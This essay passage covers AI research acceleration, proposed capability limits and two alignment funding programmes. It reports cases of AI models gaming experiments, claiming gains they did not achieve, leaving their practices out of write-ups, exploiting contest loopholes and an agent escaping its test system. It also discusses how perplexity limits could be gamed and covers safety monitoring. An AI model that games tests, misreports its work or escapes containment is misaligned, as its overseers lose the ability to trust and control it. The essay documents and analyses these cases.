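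| Source of the gain | Factor at 2023 computing levels | Share of the total (by logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Growing the network and its text equally, as Hoffmann and colleagues advised | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they examined | 2.6 | 12% |

So two ideas produced 88% of the gain. This can be consistent with the steady improvement that Ho and colleagues measured. If an invention improves efficiency more on bigger computers, and companies buy bigger computers every year, then the same invention yields a new gain every year. A plot of efficiency against time would show smooth improvement, and a reader might suppose that good ideas were arriving regularly, when companies were mostly running one good idea on bigger computers.

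The estimate involves a long extrapolation, because the largest network that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million weights, thousands of times fewer than the leading models of 2023. They left out improvements in the choice of training text because they considered the available figures too uncertain. They also studied only pretraining, so the gains from reasoning are additional to this estimate.

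Still, if they are even roughly right, small laboratories had a reason to underrate the transformer. A university group comparing it with an LSTM on a few processors would have found a useful improvement, but a company with a thousand times the computing power would have found a much larger one. Reddy's group had a similar problem with Dragon, whose advantages depended on computers that did not exist yet. A public funder backing a hundred small groups in 2017 might well have paid for the transformer without ever learning how much better it became with more computing power.

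### Can AI speed up its own research?

If AI could do AI research, a company could buy more inventions by buying more computers, and the oldest objection to milestones would be much weaker. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects an automated AI researcher by 2028, a promise with a deadline like those DARPA used to make.

AI already does most of the programming at leading AI companies. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, reports that the vast majority of people he meets at these companies now code entirely through AI systems, and argues that this automates a major component of AI research. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, but few people dispute the point about code. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes one model doing the later stages of another's training from fairly vague instructions. According to the same article,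 Anthropic thinks its Claude models can handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, which is roughly what Kuhn called normal science.

When programming gets faster, research speeds up by less, because researchers still have to choose experiments and wait for the results. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineers about 1.6 times as fast but raised the overall pace of AI progress by only 15–20%. Suppose, for illustration, that engineering takes half the time in a research project. Making it 1.6 times as fast would shorten the project by 19%, and making it infinitely fast would shorten the project by half.

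*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and that the models had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains a model to teach itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had a strong existing method to beat, 3,000 hours on graphics processors and no internet access. They had to think of ideas, program them, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

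On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. It also made training much slower, and correcting for this lowered the figure to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older work. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although the model claimed one. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that even a useless method would eventually look good by chance. Fable 5 wrote that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned the practice only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left it out of its own.

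Newer models had an easier task, because their training data probably included the human paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the published method, without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to do the same but stopped after several failed experiments. No model matched the original, so even carrying out a known idea was difficult.

Owen and Bye's test was harsher than it looks, because it compared the models with a published success, and nobody knows how many human researchers would invent something as good in one attempt with 3,000 hours of computing. As with silent grants, one failure is weak evidence that a model cannot make discoveries. The misleading reports matter more, because they mean a person has to check everything.

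Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, reached a similar result using a different method. They gave AI agents two research questions that human teams had studied but not yet published on, and asked those teams to review the agents' papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the teams rejected both papers. Reviewers may be hard on work that competes with their own, but a second model with different software failed in the same ways. *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) adds that the researchers had recorded their predictions before the agents started.

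Models do much better when somebody has already defined success. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a network as quickly as possible to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, Krizhevsky's set of small images. Fable 5 achieved the best result and also exploited loopholes in the rules.

Mathematics is the extreme case, because a proof is either valid or not. The OpenAI model whose loss Pachocki puts at about 0.76 produced groundbreaking results in mathematics, and nobody applying for a grant in 2020 could have said when they would come.

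The difference from the two failed tests of AI research is probably that proofs are easier to check. If one attempt in a thousand at a proof succeeds and the attempts are independent, 5,000 attempts have a 99% chance of including a success. A program such as Lean can check formal proofs automatically and discard the failures. With 5,000 proposed training methods, somebody has to run expensive experiments on each to find out which reported gains are real. Copies of the same model will also tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts are less independent than this calculation assumes.

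The same bottleneck could appear in other sciences. If AI makes ideas easier to produce than to test by experiment, a funder who wants faster results should probably pay for laboratories, instruments and technicians before more proposals.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how fast AI research is now accelerating. Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, extensive access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. One public clue suggests that the acceleration is modest. A comment on *Over eight months of progress in two* notes that Claude Mythos Preview was far above Anthropic's earlier trend in abilities, but that the next model, Opus 4.7, was only about one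 point above that trend. The trend rises by nearly 14 points a year, so one point is a lead of about a month. But Opus 4.7 came out so soon after Mythos that Mythos may have had little chance to help with it, and OpenAI's losses have since fallen faster than before.

According to Lorica, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. He is wise to present this as a possibility rather than a plan, since the scaling law doesn't predict when an invention will arrive.

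### A threshold that holds research back

By late 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies were discussing how to slow down. They argued that models were gaining abilities faster than people were learning to understand and monitor them, and that self-improving AI could widen this gap until people could no longer close it. OpenAI had already paused training and testing of its most capable models that September, after an AI agent escaped from the isolated system where the company was testing it.

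Pachocki published his figures partly for this purpose. He proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

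Here, companies must wait to train larger models until safety researchers reach a milestone. The milestone has no deadline, unlike one in an ordinary research contract, so nobody has to predict when the researchers will reach it. A long delay holds back the companies that want to train larger models, which gives them a reason to pay for the safety work.

Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy "way of saying there are no limits".

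Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling law and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit. First, loss doesn't capture what models learn from reinforcement learning, so a cap on it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Second, companies could make the loss figure look worse without weakening the model. Third, a cap on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

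*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an example of how easy gaming a perplexity limit could be. A model that never writes the letter Z gives every word containing it a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, though it may be extremely capable. An inspector would notice that trick, but subtler ones exist. ARPA's 1971 speech target had a related weakness, since each team could choose the difficulty of the language it attempted. Larsen and colleagues suggest having an independent body test every company's models on the same text, a remedy much like Charles Wayne's.

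Larsen and colleagues are more worried that researchers would go on inventing better training methods that their companies could not fully use while the limit was in place. If a company then broke the agreement, or a rival stole the methods, AI capabilities could jump suddenly. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on pretraining methods. That is much harder to enforce than a numerical cap, because an invention as important as the transformer may at first look like a modest improvement in translation.

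Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to estimate how much a cap would achieve. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, newer models were more able than older ones with the same perplexity, and this improvement ran at 52% of the pace of the best such models. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. It would slow the progress that the scaling law describes but leave the companies free to pursue inventions like reasoning.

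Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall ability, its skill at evading monitors and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear but harder to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) warns that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. Larsen and colleagues support even the simple cap, because they think that a flawed standard could be amended and that delay is valuable now. Delay has drawbacks too, and Altman and Brockman themselves credit AI with accelerating scientific discovery and helping to find treatments for diseases. They also say OpenAI's pause in September came "at a real competitive cost", which is why they want every other leading company to accept the same limits.

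## Alignment research with a deadline: OpenAI's Superalignment team and ARIA's Safeguarded AI

The limits that Altman and Brockman proposed would give more time for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Breakthroughs in alignment are probably as hard to schedule as any others, but researchers need ways to control very capable AI before companies build it. Funders didn't choose this deadline, and nobody knows exactly when it will come. Delays in the Human Brain Project made brain science wait, but a discovery in alignment that comes too late may be useless.

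This weakens the case for patient funding. Suppose again that a capable group has an 8% chance of a breakthrough each year. If the deadline is four years away, the group has a 28% chance of meeting it. If faster progress brings the deadline forward to two years, the chance falls to 15%, and a ten-year grant would not raise it. With twenty such groups, the chance that at least one succeeds within two years is 96%, provided that their chances are independent. A funder who is short of time therefore has more reason to pay for many different approaches at once.

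OpenAI gave its Superalignment team four years and promised it a lot of computing power. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gave the director of its Safeguarded AI programme £59 million and the freedom to change the plan.

### Four years to align a superintelligence

OpenAI announced the team in *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023). The company thought that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, could arrive that decade, and it had no way to control such a system. Its main alignment method, training models on people's judgements of their answers, would stop working once people could no longer tell good answers from bad. OpenAI wrote that it needed "scientific and technical breakthroughs" and aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years. Hari and Hari found this kind of promise with a deadline suspect, although OpenAI added that it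 might not succeed and that its research priorities would probably change.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, its head of alignment. They planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. This required three things:

1. **Training:** use other AI systems to help judge work that people cannot easily judge, and learn how models apply what people teach them to tasks nobody can supervise.
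2. **Checking:** search automatically for bad behaviour, and for signs of trouble inside the network.
3. **Testing the checks:** train misaligned models on purpose and see whether the checks catch them.

If the automated researcher had worked, the team could have made more attempts at a breakthrough by adding computers. But the team first had to make it trustworthy, which was itself an alignment problem. The models that Epoch AI tested in 2026 still produced misleading reports of their own experiments.

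The team's best-known paper, from December 2023, dealt with the first step. People supervising a superintelligence would be less capable than the system they supervised, so the researchers tested a similar arrangement with two AI models. They trained a small model, about as capable as GPT-2, and used its often mistaken answers to train the much larger GPT-4. GPT-4 outperformed the small model, and with an improved training method it did about as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The approach worked much less well for judging a chatbot's answers, which is closer to what human supervisors do. In June 2024, after the team had ended, several former members published a way to separate GPT-4's internal activity into 16 million patterns, some of which people could interpret.

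These partial results were useful, but neither came close to solving the problem. According to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a shortage of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

### The missing computing power

OpenAI had promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team how to calculate this. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

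About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised amount. OpenAI reviewed its computing budget every quarter, and between reviews managers routinely refused the team's requests for more. Most of these sources said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever joined the board's failed attempt to remove Altman. Sutskever did not return to work, which left the team without its most influential advocate. One source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. All the sources spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions.

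Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker, whom thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*, later reported that four people who worked on or closely with the team put its share of the company's computing power at between 1% and 2%. A researcher said that most of this came from the oldest machines. Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, who told him that the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers believe that OpenAI kept the better hardware for profitable work, but OpenAI disputes this.

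A first-year share of 1% or 2% is roughly what the loosest reading of the promise allowed, as long as OpenAI made up the difference later. But Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, ten months after the announcement, and the company disbanded their team of about 25 people, moving the remaining members to other work. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That September, Saunders (2024), who had also resigned from OpenAI, told a US Senate hearing that he doubted the company would be ready in time.

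OpenAI maintains that it kept its promise. According to BNN Bloomberg (2024), its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told lawmakers in a letter that the company would continue to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over several years, and that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. The original announcement partly supports this, since OpenAI wrote there that it expected many teams to contribute. However, it set the computing power aside for aligning superintelligence, and described making current products such as ChatGPT safer as separate work. If OpenAI counts both, the promise is much easier to keep.

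Altman and Brockman also defended the new arrangement, saying that safety work needed rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop" with the models under development. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took this argument seriously but accepted that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Researchers can learn a lot from existing models, and methods designed for future ones may prove irrelevant. But a company that studies only its current models may not be ready for one that behaves differently.

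OpenAI had set no dates for giving the researchers particular amounts of computing power, even though they had a deadline for solving alignment. In Manso's model, a funder who wants exploration must commit credibly in advance, and managers who reopen the budget every quarter have made no such commitment. OpenAI's freedom to reassign computers had helped it switch quickly to reasoning models, but also left the alignment team with no protection when other groups wanted those computers.

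### A gatekeeper for AI

ARIA is a British public agency based on the ARPA model. The *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023) from DSIT, the UK's science ministry, gives it "maximum autonomy" over its choice of research, so ministers do not pick its programmes. Programme directors usually serve three years, with a possible two-year extension, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design*. They set technical goals, end projects that are not working and redirect others.

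David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as "davidad", designed Safeguarded AI. In his original plan, Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, argued that tests cannot show that an AI system is safe, because testers can try only a limited number of questions and users will think of others. He wanted mathematical guarantees instead. For an AI that balances an electricity grid, his approach would work roughly like this:

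1. Engineers, helped by AI, write a mathematical model of the grid and a safety limit, such as a maximum probability of a blackout.
2. They train an AI controller to run the grid.
3. A second AI searches for a proof that the controller will stay within the limit.
4. A small, simple program checks the proof. If the proof fails, a more cautious backup controller takes over.

Dalrymple called this arrangement a "gatekeeper". Because a simple program checks the proof, people would have to trust that program and the model of the grid, but not the AI that found the proof. If the model left out a way for the grid to fail, a valid proof would not protect against that failure.

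The programme's three parts were mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. Dalrymple expected to hold the theorists' initial project plans "lightly" and let researchers change problems every few months, or even monthly. He also had a rough outside deadline of 15 years. He thought AI developers might agree to use powerful systems only behind gatekeepers if the necessary research took less time than that and the systems, used this way, offered more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

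### ARIA changes its plan

The programme's biggest single commitment was to machine learning. ARIA (2025) planned to give £18 million, nearly a third of the programme's budget, to one organisation that would do all of this work.

ARIA stopped the competition shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that the last four or five leading models had exceeded his expectations. He now expected AI companies to develop many of the required abilities anyway, and told colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised that this was possible, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive. Applicants had already put work into their bids for the cancelled award.

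In 2026, Dalrymple became an adviser after almost three years, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA also dropped its next call for applications in areas such as energy and supply chains that year, but let existing projects finish. ARIA had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which turned out to be wrong. Ammann added in the new plan on the same page that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

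| | Original plan | Plan by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Describe physical systems and check proofs about AI controllers | A broader toolkit that large numbers of AI agents can use |
| Machine learning | One £18 million award | Cancelled, with the money moved to tools |
| Applications | Electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and similar systems | Cybersecurity first |
| Wider aim | Agreement to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers | A society that can better withstand advanced AI |

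Dalrymple's forecast about proofs has held up well. By late 2026 AI systems were solving famous open problems in mathematics, so an £18 million laboratory to develop specialised proof-finding models might well have been obsolete before it finished. ARIA cancelled the laboratory before signing a contract, unlike MITI, which kept funding its special hardware while ordinary processors caught up.

### Choosing a new target every eight weeks

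The cybersecurity work also relies on AI companies' progress. Mathematical proof can rule out whole classes of software flaw, but it has taken a great deal of work. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), notes that verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or between one and two lines per person per working day. AI might greatly reduce this work. In a 2025 benchmark, general-purpose language models produced programs with valid proofs for 82% of tasks in one programming language, but only 27% in another.

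Nobody knows how quickly these abilities will improve, so ARIA does not decide in advance what results it wants. Each team works in eight-week sprints. It spends six weeks building and verifying a piece of software, gives an independent "red team" a week to attack it, and spends the last week studying the results and agreeing a new target with ARIA. The attacks matter because the description of what the software should do may be incomplete even if the proof is correct. A project that runs for the full 15 months will have about eight sprints.

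These milestones are strict and dated, but the researchers choose each one only after seeing the result of the last, so they never have to promise what AI will let them prove a year later. The method suits software, which a team can build and attack within weeks. It would work much less well in a search for a new theory of alignment, because eight weeks without results would reveal almost nothing about its progress.

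ARIA had planned to fund three to six software teams and one red team with £20 million, and is now backing eight projects with £22 million. If the projects started on 1 September 2026 as planned, they had completed only one sprint by early December.

### Two changes of course

Events disrupted both plans within about two years. ARIA's director no longer thought the original work was the best use of the money, so the agency moved the funding to other parts of the same programme. OpenAI closed its team before the problem was solved and, by most insiders' accounts, before providing the promised resources. ARIA published its reasons and a new plan, which makes its decisions easier to examine, though nearly everything known about them comes from ARIA itself.

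ARIA's flexibility also had a drawback, because the programme moved away from the question that made it relevant to alignment. Secure software limits the damage that a misaligned AI or a criminal can do, but it does not align the AI. Ammann lists as an open question whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable until 2030. ARIA's plan therefore depends partly on AI companies solving a problem that OpenAI once gave to its Superalignment team.

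It is too early to say that either group missed its deadline, because OpenAI's four years end in July 2027 and Safeguarded AI runs until the end of that year. ARIA has some preparatory results but has not yet shown that its tools make important systems safer. For example, one team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. Nobody can tell whether the full 20% would have produced a breakthrough at OpenAI, but it would at least have let the team try its more ambitious experiments.

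After the team closed, Leike continued alignment work at Anthropic, and Sutskever founded a company called Safe Superintelligence. Closing the team may still have delayed alignment research that was already urgent. In 2026 Altman said that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The 20% in that headline is for monitoring AI systems, which may catch a misaligned model but does not by itself provide a way to align one.

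Other funders spread their support more widely. The UK government's AI Security Institute created The Alignment Project, an international fund for independent researchers. OpenAI gave it $7.5 million, saying that no single organisation could make advanced AI safe. Such a fund can back approaches that a company would ignore, but OpenAI said that independent researchers often lack the computing power and access to leading models that some experiments need. OpenAI's grant was less than 1% of what The New Yorker thought the Superalignment promise might have been worth.

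The chipmaker Nvidia has offered to fill part of this gap. Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* reports that in October 2026 the company promised British safety researchers $50 million of computing power a year for five years. Nvidia had not yet said how laboratories would share it, but they can at least check each year whether that year's amount has arrived.
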